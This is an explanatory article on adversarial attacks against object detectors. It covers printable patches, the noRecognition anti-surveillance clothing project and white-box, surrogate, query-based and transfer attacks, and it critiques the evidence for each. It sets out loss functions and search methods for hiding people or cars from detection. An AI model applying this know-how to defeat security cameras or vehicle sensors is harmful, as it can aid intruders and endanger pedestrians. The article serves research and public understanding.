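$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. The other two terms make the patch suitable for printing. $L_{\text{nps}}$, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel $p$ of the patch $P$ is from the nearest colour in a set $C$ that a printer can reproduce:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p \in P} \; \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

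If a printer could produce only greys of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.6 would add 0.1 to the sum. $L_{\text{tv}}$, the total variation, compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{(p - p_{\text{below}})^2 + (p - p_{\text{right}})^2}$$

A pixel of 0.9 with neighbours of 0.5 and 0.6 adds 0.5, while the same pixel with neighbours of 0.87 and 0.86 adds only 0.05. The search therefore favours patches with smooth colour changes over noisy ones. At each step, the researchers also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise at random, as in expectation over transformation.

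Thys and colleagues tried lowering the objectness score, the "person" score, or the product of the two. The table gives the share of the original detections that remained at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Detections that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

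The first row is 100 percent by definition because the same detector produced the boxes. A square of random noise removed about 13 percent of the detections. The objectness patch removed about 74 percent, so roughly 61 percentage points of its effect came from its pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

The patch trained to lower the "person" score did little better than noise. Lowering that score tends to make the detector switch to another class. One patch, trained to lower the product of both scores, came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 classified it as one. An alarm that responds only to people would ignore a teddy bear, but the detector still reports an object. Thys and colleagues also expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors that have no "teddy bear" class.

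All these figures come from patches pasted into photographs. The researchers also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked quite well but reported no detection rate. The patch had to be in the right place, because they had optimised it only at the centre of the body. It also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. They believed that, with a good simulation of clothing, a printed T-shirt could make its wearer "virtually invisible" to cameras that use YOLO.

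A single square patch leaves most of the body uncovered. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* also describes Universal Physical Camouflage, an attack that uses several patches trained against Faster R-CNN, including ones for the face, arms and legs.

### Searching for a picture that looks natural

A bright, smeared square is easy for a guard to notice. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, restricted the search to patches that look like ordinary pictures. They used a generator $G$ from a GAN already trained on photographs. Such a generator turns a short list of random numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into a picture. The attacker leaves the weights of the generator and the detector unchanged and searches only over $z$:

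$$\min_{z} \; L_{\text{obj}}\big(x \oplus G(z)\big) + \beta L_{\text{tv}}\big(G(z)\big)$$

Here $x \oplus G(z)$ is a photograph $x$ with the patch pasted onto each person. Hu and colleagues used an already trained generator and needed only one good picture from it. UEA also uses a generator, but its attacker trains the generator to alter any image.

As before, the gradient runs from the objectness score to the patch's pixels, but it then continues through the generator to $z$. A patch of 200 by 160 pixels has 96,000 colour values, while a latent vector typically has at most a few hundred numbers. Changing one of those numbers alters the whole picture, for example by turning a dog's head or changing its fur. The attacker can no longer add a speck of noise in one corner, so the patch still looks like a dog.

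This restriction can weaken the attack. The pixel search could also produce any picture the generator can, so the best natural-looking patch cannot have a lower loss than the best patch of any kind. If the best pixel patch lowers a person's score to 0.2 and the best dog picture lowers it to 0.35, both hide the person at a detection threshold of 0.4, but only the pixel patch does at 0.25. The attacker can recover some strength by letting $z$ move far from the values on which the generator was trained, but this distorts the pictures.

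The argument compares the best possible patches, which real searches may not find. A natural picture may also lose less when printed and filmed. Ma and colleagues' false signs, which looked like logos or graffiti, beat an earlier pixel attack in physical tests, so a natural appearance doesn't always weaken an attack in practice.

Diffusion models give attackers a wider choice of images, and text-to-image versions let them describe the design in words. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* covers several latent-diffusion attacks that produce patches. These attacks are slow, which is a drawback on live video but matters much less for a printed shirt, because the attacker computes the pattern only once.

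Researchers have also studied how patches perform once printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Guesmi and colleagues (2024) designed a natural-looking patch that tolerates creases in clothing. Another 2024 study found that differences in how cameras process images affect whether a patch works. A camouflage from 2025 addresses changes in viewpoint and lighting.

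### From screen to print

The clearest measurements of how much effectiveness adversarial patterns lose when printed come from cars filmed from above. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the loss function from Thys and colleagues to a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures of cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

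They tried two designs. One was a 1189 by 841 millimetre sheet for the car's roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. They optimised both on footage of the same places, printed them on coated paper and tested them on three cars.

For the digital tests, Du and colleagues pasted the patches into images and calculated the average percentage by which each car's objectness score fell. For the printed tests, they had no matching frames with and without the patch, so they divided the average score in the patched video by the average score in a video without patches. The table converts that ratio into a percentage reduction. The two measures are only similar, so small differences between the digital and printed results mean little.

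| Scene and patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

On the side street, the printed roof patch lowered the cars' scores by an average of 73 percent across six combinations of car, lighting and motion, compared with 71 percent on screen. The strips were stronger than the roof patch on screen but clearly weaker in print. In the car park, the printed patch lowered the blue car's score by 79 percent and the white car's by only 25 percent, although the blue car's score was lower to begin with.

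There is thus no fixed discount for going from screen to print. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips suffered because they depend on their position relative to the car, which small errors in placement, a change of viewpoint or a partly hidden strip can disturb. A sheet on the roof moves with the car. (Du and colleagues tested the strips only on parked cars.)

Woo and Lee's paper reports digital and physical results, but only the digital ones are new. Its table of printed results credits Du and colleagues and repeats their values, and the frame totals also match. The two papers therefore contain one set of print measurements, from three cars in two places, rather than two independent sets.

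In their print tests, Du and colleagues also filmed only cars with optimised patches and cars without patches, with no printed random pattern as a control. In the car park, the optimised patches lowered scores by an average of 51 percent in print, and a random pattern had lowered them by 51 percent on screen. Any busy sheet of paper covering the roof might have produced much of the printed patches' effect.

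Woo and Lee's new digital results are another reason to ask for this control. Their detector scored 56.22 percent mAP on clean images of the side street. A random pattern on the roof lowered this to 20.01 percent, and the optimised pattern lowered it to 5.98 percent. The random pattern alone therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost.

Their conclusion about simulated weather depends on the measure. Like Du and colleagues, they found that patches trained with simulated rain, snow and fog lowered objectness less, and they concluded that the simulation was unnecessary. But in all six comparisons in their table, these patches lowered the detector's mAP more. For patches on the roof, mAP was 4.10 percent with simulated weather and 5.98 percent without it.

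This can happen because a larger average fall in objectness doesn't always hide more cars. Suppose two cars each have an objectness score of 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5. A patch that lowers both scores to 0.45 hides both cars, an average reduction of 50 percent. A patch that lowers one score to 0 and the other to 0.6 has an average reduction of 67 percent but hides only one car. The simulated weather may have helped an attacker who wants cars to go undetected.

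Woo and Lee also tested the smoothness term in the loss, using the strips around the car. Without the term, the patch lowered objectness by 33.18 percent. The reduction rose to 80.79 percent with a weight of 1 and fell back to 47.19 percent with a weight of 40, which made the patch almost a single colour. Some smoothness helped even in these digital tests, where the patch did not have to be printed. One likely reason is that the patch shrinks to a small part of an aerial image, which averages out fine noise before it reaches the detector.

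Some physical tests use a screen instead of print. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered the whole scene behind a person with an adversarial texture. In simulation, the share of people that YOLOv5s detected fell by 43 percentage points. With the texture on a 70-inch monitor, the detector missed the person in 70 percent of video frames. The attack still worked when filmed by a camera, but a monitor emits its own light, doesn't crease and isn't limited to the colors a printer can produce, so the result is weak evidence that the attack would work on clothing.

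### noRecognition

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, spent a year developing patterns for clothes and cars in a project called noRecognition. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, he began with tests on single algorithms, then moved to a reinforcement-learning system that, in his words, could "paint". Whenever a detector recognised something wearing the pattern, the system changed the pattern and tested it again.

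In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For patterns, the basic update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta \,(R - b)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(P)$$

where $\pi_\phi(P)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\phi$ produces the pattern $P$. $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward of recent patterns, and $\eta$ is the step size. A natural choice of reward is 1 minus the detector's confidence.

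Suppose the model produces four patterns, and a detector finds the wearer with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with an average of 0.25. The update makes the last two patterns more likely and the first two less likely, so the next batch will tend to resemble the patterns that worked better. The formula uses the gradient of the pattern-making model, not the detector's, so this kind of search needs only the detector's scores. However, it requires a very large number of trials.

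noRecognition does not rely on trial and error alone. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur-radio blog's account of the project's research page, describes two groups of computers. One runs reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search, and the other follows the detectors' gradients. The gradient search uses a loss with terms for objectness, smoothness and printable colours, as Thys and colleagues did in 2019.

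The project reports 31.7 million trials on eleven targets. The best result on a detector extracted from a real camera was non-detection in 148 of 240 tests (61.7 percent). The project also reports 90 percent on YOLOv5, a detector from 2020. Assodigitale stresses that these scores come from digital tests, which simulated printing and filming and had full access to the models' weights. The measurements on cars seen from above show that a pattern can keep all of its effectiveness when printed or lose more than half, so these scores can't be used to predict how well a real shirt would work.

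If the 240 tests were independent, the 61.7 percent would have a margin of error of about six points either way. It is also a raw count, so it includes people whom the detector missed because the garment covered them. According to hamradio.my, the project measures this effect by repeating each test with a solid black garment of the same size and subtracting the result. The project also tests patterns on people who were not used in the search and reports the worst camera angle. These are good precautions, better than those in many academic papers. A garment with a random pattern would be a stricter control than a black one, since random patterns lowered scores considerably in the tests on cars.

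Even if a detector's true miss rate were 61.7 percent, a camera might still record someone walking past. If the camera takes five usable frames of a passer-by, responds to a single detection, and has an independent 61.7 percent chance of missing her in each frame, she has only about a 9 percent chance of passing unnoticed. The real chance would be higher because misses in neighbouring frames are usually related, but testing whole video clips would still be more informative than testing single images.

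The Israeli news site Srugim reports Swearingen as saying that his noRecognition model fooled all eleven open-source detection algorithms in the project. Assodigitale notes that nobody has shown a single pattern that works against all of them. Both can be true, because the model can make a different pattern for each detector. But a person wearing one shirt walks past cameras that run different detectors, and doesn't know which camera runs which.

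Accounts also differ about what the eleven targets are. Assodigitale lists Flock licence-plate readers, Axon body cameras and cameras that use Clearview AI. hamradio.my lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, but no vehicle or plate detectors. Srugim describes the targets as open-source systems similar to those in such products, which may explain the difference. Success against a similar model is weaker evidence that a pattern works on a product than success against the product itself.

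### One car and one camera

The first public test was at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026. TechSpot reports that Swearingen and Donut Media, a car video channel, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." According to the project, the camera recorded the car but raised no alert.

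The project has not published the camera's alert logs, so nobody else can check what the software registered. Even if the logs confirmed the account, a test with one car and one camera would show only that the pattern can work. A convincing test would involve driving the car past the camera many times, with and without the wrap, and comparing the logs.

The unwrapped runs matter because the cameras also fail on ordinary cars. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, the town of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29 percent of the time, though reading a plate is a different task from detecting a car. If a camera missed one ordinary car in three, a single wrapped car could pass undetected by luck, but if it missed one in a thousand, the same result would be strong evidence that the wrap worked.

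The test also provides little evidence about shirts. Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* points out that the real-world test used a car, while the project mainly offers clothing. A wrap is smooth, stays in place and covers most of the car, whereas a shirt folds and leaves the head and legs visible. The 61.7 percent figure comes from a person detector, so it doesn't support the car result.

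Swearingen has a financial interest in his patterns. According to Auto.cz, he asked for 5,000 dollars on Kickstarter and had already received almost sixteen times as much. Backers can order clothes with a shared pattern or pay more for a pattern that the project will never publish. Srugim reports that Swearingen also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies cannot retrain their detectors on them. That is reasonable, but it also prevents independent tests of the patterns that are supposed to work best.

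Others are selling or showing similar clothes. The Italian company Cap_able sells garments intended to make software classify the wearer as a dog, zebra or giraffe. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (September 2026), Koebler reported watching a demonstration of a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. A journalist's eyewitness account is better evidence than a seller's claim, but one demonstration cannot establish how often a shirt works for other people, at other distances or with other cameras.

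Such designs can also stop working. In 2010, Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up designed to prevent face detection. According to Assodigitale, he now warns that those looks no longer work.

### Privacy and security

Swearingen calls privacy a fundamental right and presents his patterns as a way to opt out of tracking. Srugim reports that he told TechCrunch he had skipped a protest the year before because he feared cameras would identify participants.

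Automated tracking in the United States is extensive enough to make this concern reasonable. Schneier on Security's *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (2025) quotes an account of a lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, where the city's 176 Flock cameras had logged one plaintiff, a retired veteran, 526 times between mid-February and early July, about four times a day, and another plaintiff 849 times. According to data reviewed by 404 Media and cited by the same blog in July 2026, police departments had used Flock cameras to search for specific people at least hundreds of times. Some searches referred to a person's race or signs of their political views.

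Bitdefender explains that the patterns are meant to defeat only the software that identifies objects, logs plates and triggers alerts, and that a person watching the recording would still see the car. Supporters can argue that this is a reasonable compromise, because police could still examine footage of a particular crime but could no longer follow everyone automatically.

One objection to the patterns is that they work equally well for criminals. Thys and colleagues warned that an intruder could pass a security camera unnoticed by holding a printed piece of cardboard towards it. If a guard relies on alerts to decide which screen to watch, the guard may not see an intruder the detector has missed, even though the camera records them. Such wraps are not illegal at present, but Auto.cz expects that authorities may want to ban them on the grounds that they help criminals.

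A shirt that hides its wearer from a surveillance camera might also endanger them in traffic, by making them harder to detect for a car whose software resembles the camera's. SwRI, an engineering research institute in Texas, gives the similar example of a pattern on the back of a stopped bus that makes a collision-avoidance system mistake the bus for a shopping bag. Many cars also have radar or other sensors, and nobody has measured the risk for noRecognition's patterns.

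Moderately effective patterns are more useful for a planned break-in than for everyday privacy. Someone who wants to avoid being tracked has to get past many unfamiliar cameras every day. If a pattern had prevented 61.7 percent of the detections of the Norfolk veteran, the cameras would still have logged him about 200 times, more than once a day, which is enough to reveal a good deal about his routine. An intruder has to get past only one camera once, may be able to learn its model in advance, and can optimise a pattern on footage of the site.

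These patterns can even work against the wearer's privacy. Police search Flock footage with descriptions such as a person in an orange vest and a construction hat. If the software detects someone in a bright geometric shirt, the shirt makes that person easier to find in footage from other cameras. A wrapped Yaris is easier to find too, because the software can also pick out cars by their stickers and other details.

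Laws can also limit tracking. Since February 2025, the EU has generally prohibited the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with specific exceptions. Where it applies, such a rule protects people whatever they wear. Because it restricts identification and not detection in general, a security system can still detect an intruder, but a camera could also still log that a person in a particular coat had passed. In places without effective limits, people who object to being tracked have fewer choices. Schappert (2026) reports in *Fighting Flock* that they are trying everything from physical barriers to computer-generated patterns.

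## What the attacker must know: stand-in models and queries

Most of the searches described so far used the target detector's weights, at least while the attacker was computing the pattern. An attacker who knows less can still search, but with other methods that have different drawbacks.

| What the attacker has | How the search can run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Gradient steps on the target itself | Getting hold of the model |
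| Architecture or training data, but not the weights | Gradient steps on a surrogate that resembles the target | Gathering data and training the surrogate |
| Boxes and scores in reply to queries | Estimated gradients or random search | Hundreds or thousands of queries per image |
| Boxes and labels only | Trial and error, guided only by whether a detection changes | Thousands of queries per image |
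| Only the task, such as "find cars" | Gradient steps on public detectors, in the hope that the result transfers | A weak effect on many targets |

The first row is the white-box setting and the last three are black-box. Some researchers call the second "gray-box".

### With the weights

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared five attacks that have public code on COCO's 5,000 validation images in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. They allowed ten iterations and pixel changes of at most 10 levels out of 255. Two of the attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, place visible patches that don't work under the limit on pixel changes, so the researchers lifted it for them. The third was TOG. Cai and colleagues designed the other two, CAT and EBAD, to transfer to unknown detectors. The table gives the percentage mAP that remained after each attack and the time each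 took per image.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Faster R-CNN: seconds | YOLOv3: mAP | YOLOv3: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | – | 52.8 | – |
| DPatch | 54.4 | 4.5 | 50.7 | 1.0 |
| DPAttack | 46.5 | 2.4 | 45.0 | 2.4 |
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8 | 3.9 | 21.7 | 0.9 |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2 | 6.9 | 32.1 | 1.2 |
| TOG, fabrication | 45.0 | 8.7 | 38.3 | 0.9 |
| CAT, both detectors | 48.4 | 28.6 | 44.3 | 28.6 |
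| EBAD, target only | 45.1 | 20.0 | 41.2 | 7.7 |
| EBAD, both detectors | 45.0 | 32.3 | 42.4 | 27.3 |

(The paper also states each result as a percentage drop, but three of those percentages don't match its mAP values.)

Untargeted TOG did by far the most damage, and the table probably understates how much. When Chow and colleagues ran TOG on another dataset with ten iterations and a slightly smaller limit, the attack left Faster R-CNN at 2.64 percent. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for newer software and warn that their results may differ from the originals.

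They allowed only ten iterations because a defender can easily notice repeated queries. That makes sense when the attacker has to query someone else's detector, but an attacker who has the weights can run the search on their own computer, where the defender can't see it. The limit therefore puts slow white-box attacks such as DPatch, which used up to 200,000 iterations, at an unnecessary disadvantage.

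CAT and EBAD also used the target's gradients in this test, so these results don't show how well they transfer.

### A surrogate that resembles the target

An attacker without the weights may still know the architecture or have similar training data. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much each piece of knowledge helps the attacker. Their target was an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained a surrogate model for each level of knowledge, attacked it with FGSM and tested the altered images on the target.

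| What the attacker had | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Weights | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who guessed the wrong architecture and gathered their own data did only 10 points worse than one who had the model's weights. Heavily blurring that attacker's training data raised accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 percent.

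This suggests that hiding a model gives little protection, but the test's design made that conclusion more likely. FGSM takes a single step and makes poor use of the model's weights. A multi-step white-box attack might well have pushed accuracy close to zero and widened the gap. The target was also a small classifier, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* offers similar evidence for detectors. It covers four versions of DETR, with two sizes of backbone and with or without a finer final feature map. The paper measures transfer from a surrogate $n$ to a target $m$ by dividing the average precision lost on the target by the average precision lost on the surrogate:

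$$TR_{m,n} = \frac{AP^m_{\text{clean}} - AP^m_{\text{adv}(n)}}{AP^n_{\text{clean}} - AP^n_{\text{adv}(n)}}$$

Within this family, a surrogate worked almost as well as the target's own weights. On COCO, PGD lowered the AP of the version with the smaller backbone from 0.420 to 0.095. The same images lowered the AP of the version with the larger backbone and the finer map from 0.449 to about 0.094. This is a transfer rate of 109.3 percent, since the second version lost 0.355 and the first lost 0.325. PGD with the second version's own weights lowered its AP to 0.090.

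The same attack transferred less well to Faster R-CNN, at 54.8 percent, which is still a loss of about 0.18 AP. Sharing a backbone helped UEA but made little difference here. Images built on a DETR with ResNet-101 transferred at 51.0 percent to this Faster R-CNN, which uses ResNet-50.

The transfer rate can mislead when it is used to compare attacks. FGSM's transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 66.9 percent, higher than PGD's, and the paper suggests that this simple attack may have advantages in black-box settings. But FGSM lowered the surrogate's AP by only 0.127, so a 66.9 percent rate means it lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 0.085. PGD lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by about twice as much, despite its lower transfer rate.

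### Searching with scores

An attacker who can send images to the target and read the boxes and scores can estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to change one pixel value at a time and measure the effect on the score. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so a single step would take about 270,000 queries.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that Ilyas and colleagues applied to black-box attacks on classifiers in 2018, changes all the pixels at once in random directions. If $s(x)$ is the score of the box over a car, the estimate is

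$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ s(x + \sigma u_i) - s(x - \sigma u_i) \big]\, u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is an array of random numbers the size of the image, and $\sigma$ is a small constant. Suppose the score is 0.803 when the attacker adds one pattern and 0.797 when they subtract it. The pattern raises the score, so it gets a positive weight in the sum. The attacker then moves the image the opposite way to lower the score. With 50 patterns, one step takes 100 queries and ten steps take 1,000. The estimate is rough because 50 directions cover very little of a 270,000-dimensional space.

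Random search doesn't need the gradient. Square Attack, for example, picks a random square in the image, changes its colours as much as the limit allows, and queries the detector. It keeps the change if this helps the attack; otherwise, it discards the change and tries another square. Sparse-RS uses a similar search to find a small number of pixels to change strongly.

*Out-of-the-box* tested Square Attack and Sparse-RS on a small YOLOv11 detector, using COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. Each attack could run for at most 3,500 iterations. Square Attack had a limit on the overall size of the change, and Sparse-RS could alter half a percent of the pixel values.

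| Goal | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: queries | Sparse-RS: success | Sparse-RS: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection | 27.7% | 274 | 76.9% | 432 |
| Change the label | 5.4% | 840 | 5.6% | 930 |
| Add a false detection | 79.2% | 107 | 88.2% | 104 |

The average query counts appear to leave out failed attempts. Square Attack failed to remove the detection on 72 percent of images, and if those runs had used all 3,500 iterations, the average could not be as low as 274. If each failure is counted as 3,500 queries, an attacker would need about 9,400 queries per hidden object with Square Attack and about 1,500 with Sparse-RS.

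Hiding objects was harder on the transformer detector RT-DETR, where Square Attack succeeded on 8.1 percent of images and Sparse-RS on 18.0 percent. Adding a false detection was easier on RT-DETR than on YOLO, and both attacks succeeded on over 90 percent of images with an average of about 19 queries.

### Boxes and labels only: BlackCAtt

Without scores, the attacker can't tell whether a change has brought a box closer to the threshold, only whether the box is still there, has a new label or has disappeared. *Out-of-the-box* introduces BlackCAtt, a method that deals with this by first finding the pixels the detection depends on.

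The attack looks for a minimal sufficient set of pixels. The detector still reports the object when all other pixels are masked, but not if any pixel in the set is masked too. A program called ReX finds such a set by covering parts of the picture, checking whether the detector still reports the object, and ranking the pixels by importance. It then uses the ranking to pick a small sufficient set.

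In an invented example, a picture of a dog on grass is divided into four parts: head, body, grass and sky. The detector finds nothing when only the head or only the grass is visible, but it reports a dog when both are. The head and the grass are then a minimal sufficient set, and an attacker might make the dog's box disappear by altering only the grass.

Such dependence on the surroundings is common. The set lay at least partly outside the object's box in 62 percent of images for YOLO, 63 percent for RT-DETR and 75 percent for Faster R-CNN. In a preliminary test on YOLO, one simple change to the pixels inside the box removed 7.8 percent of detections, and a change to pixels outside it removed 3.3 percent. Successful changes covered an average of about 950 pixels outside the box and about 3,000 inside.

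The full attack adds noise to the whole set, or only to the part inside or outside the box. After each attempt, it checks the boxes and labels. Once an attempt works, the attack tries weaker noise and, in one version, fewer pixels, to make the change less visible. Another version places 3 to 15 soft-edged spots of noise on the most important points.

Under a limit on how different the picture may look, the first version of the attack removed 28.4 percent of YOLO's detections, and the second, which ranks the pixels with another program, DRISE, removed 32.7 percent. Random noise over the whole image removed 0.3 percent, and noise around the edges of the box removed 10.0 percent. The pixel sets clearly help, but both comparisons are with undirected noise. A comparison with one of the more sophisticated attacks the paper cites that use only the final decision would have been more informative.

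If the attacker has scores, they can confine other attacks to the same pixels. With this restriction, Square Attack changed 7.2 percent of pixel values instead of 98.7 percent, while its success at removing detections fell only from 27.7 to 24.0 percent. BlackCAtt's score-based search, under the same limit as Sparse-RS, removed 58.2 percent of detections using 133 queries, compared with 432 for Sparse-RS.

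That reduction in detector calls disappears when the calls used to find the pixels are included. ReX makes about 2,125 calls for each image, which brings the total to roughly 2,260, five times as many as Sparse-RS. The attacker can reuse the pixel set to try other goals on the same image, but not for the next frame of a video. BlackCAtt's main advantage is therefore that its changes are harder to see.

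Success rates were much lower in pictures with several objects, which street scenes usually contain. In a small test of 200 images, removal succeeded 16.0 percent of the time with BlackCAtt's score-based search and 13.0 percent with Sparse-RS. The paper reports 58.2 percent for single objects, yet describes the results of the small test as similar to the main ones.

BlackCAtt can fail when a picture contains more than one sufficient set, because it finds and attacks only one set per object. If the dog's head and body are also enough for a detection, altering the grass doesn't hide the dog.

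### Nothing but the task

An attacker who can't query the target has to compute the attack on other detectors and hope that it transfers. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to test every combination of seven detectors as surrogate and target, on 500 images. Of the 49 pairs, 42 measure transfer, because in the other seven the surrogate and target are the same detector.

The table shows the percentage drop in each target's mAP. The last column comes from a separate test on 5,000 images with random noise added under the same limit. GLIP is a detector pretrained on images together with text.

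| Target | Its own weights | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 27.4 | 19.1 (Faster R-CNN) | 7.1 (YOLOv3, MobileNet) | 5.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4 | 14.0 (RetinaNet) | 7.8 (YOLOv3, MobileNet) | 5.9 |
| DETR | 8.0 | 8.8 (RetinaNet) | 7.2 (FCOS) | 5.5 |
| FCOS | 18.3 | 7.7 (RetinaNet) | 5.9 (GLIP) | 4.4 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4 | 7.6 (YOLOv3, Darknet) | 3.0 (RetinaNet) | 2.4 |
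| YOLOv3, Darknet | 22.8 | 6.2 (YOLOv3, MobileNet) | 3.8 (RetinaNet) | 2.8 |
| GLIP | 14.9 | 5.3 (FCOS) | 3.0 (DETR) | 3.3–4.1 |

Only 7 of the 42 pairs produced a drop of at least 10 percent, and in all of them the target was RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN. Many of the others did little better than noise. Sharing a backbone didn't guarantee success. RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR all use ResNet-50, yet images built on Faster R-CNN lowered FCOS's performance by only 6.6 percent.

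Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector's resistance to white-box attacks is not correlated with its resistance to transferred ones. The YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost 43.4 percent to an attack built using its own weights, the most of any detector, but an average of 4.4 percent to attacks built using the other six detectors.

The low figures partly reflect the choice of attack, because EBAD tries to give objects a chosen wrong label, not to lower mAP as far as possible. DETR lost 8.0 percent of its mAP to EBAD when the attack was computed with DETR's own weights. In the study of detection transformers, PGD lowered DETR's AP by more than three quarters under the same limit and with the same number of iterations. With DETR as the surrogate, EBAD took 9.0 percent, or about 5 points, off Faster R-CNN, whereas PGD took about 18 points off a similar Faster R-CNN. The results for the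 42 pairs are a better guide to which detectors resemble one another than to how much damage an attacker could do.

### Why several surrogates work better than one

An attacker with several surrogates can search for one perturbation that works on all of them. In the method that Nguyen and colleagues credit to Cai and colleagues, the attacker minimises a weighted average of the losses:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_m,\, x + \delta,\, y), \qquad \sum_{m} \alpha_m = 1$$

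Here $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of surrogate $m$, and $\alpha_m$ sets how much that surrogate counts. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the attack succeeds. Every step needs a gradient from each surrogate, so four surrogates take about four times as much computation as one.

As a simple model of the benefit, suppose each detector's gradient is a sum $c + e_m$. The term $c$ is common to all detectors, because they all respond to things like wheels and faces, while $e_m$ is specific to detector $m$. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so a step along one detector's $e_m$ has almost no effect on another detector.

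Suppose the common part $c$ has length 1 and each surrogate's peculiar part $e_m$ has length 3. Moving the image one unit along a single surrogate's gradient lowers the target's score by $1/\sqrt{1 + 3^2} = 0.32$, because only the common part affects the target. Averaging four gradients leaves $c$ unchanged but shrinks the peculiar part to $3/\sqrt{4} = 1.5$, because the four peculiar parts point in different directions. Moving the image one unit along the averaged gradient therefore lowers the target's score by $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2} = 0.55$.

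With the target's own gradient, the score would fall by $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$. More surrogates bring the effect closer to 1 but never above it, so they can't replace access to the target's weights. Under this model, the surrogates should also differ from one another. If all four are versions of YOLO, their peculiar parts will partly agree, and averaging won't remove what they share.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with three groups of surrogates. They used EBAD to perturb images, with RetinaNet as the target during the search, and then ran other detectors on these images. The paper refers to 26 unseen detectors, but its results table lists 23, including a few that had served as surrogates. The table below gives the percentage drop in mAP for eight detectors that had not been surrogates. RTMDet is a recent fast detector, and Grounding DINO, like GLIP, was pretrained on images and text.

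| Detector | Random noise | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | Those two, FCOS and SSD | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
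| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Attacks using four surrogates were more effective than those using two against every detector in this table. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain to the group's diversity, but the group was also larger. A test with four similar surrogates would separate the effect of diversity from the effect of size.

The result for DETR shows that convolutional detectors can serve as surrogates for a transformer, which the study of detection transformers did not test. The attack harmed the newest detectors much less. Using GLIP as a surrogate made the attack slightly more effective against Grounding DINO than using the other pair did, but less effective against older detectors. The newer detectors may be more robust because of their design or because they were trained on more data, or they may differ more from the surrogates.

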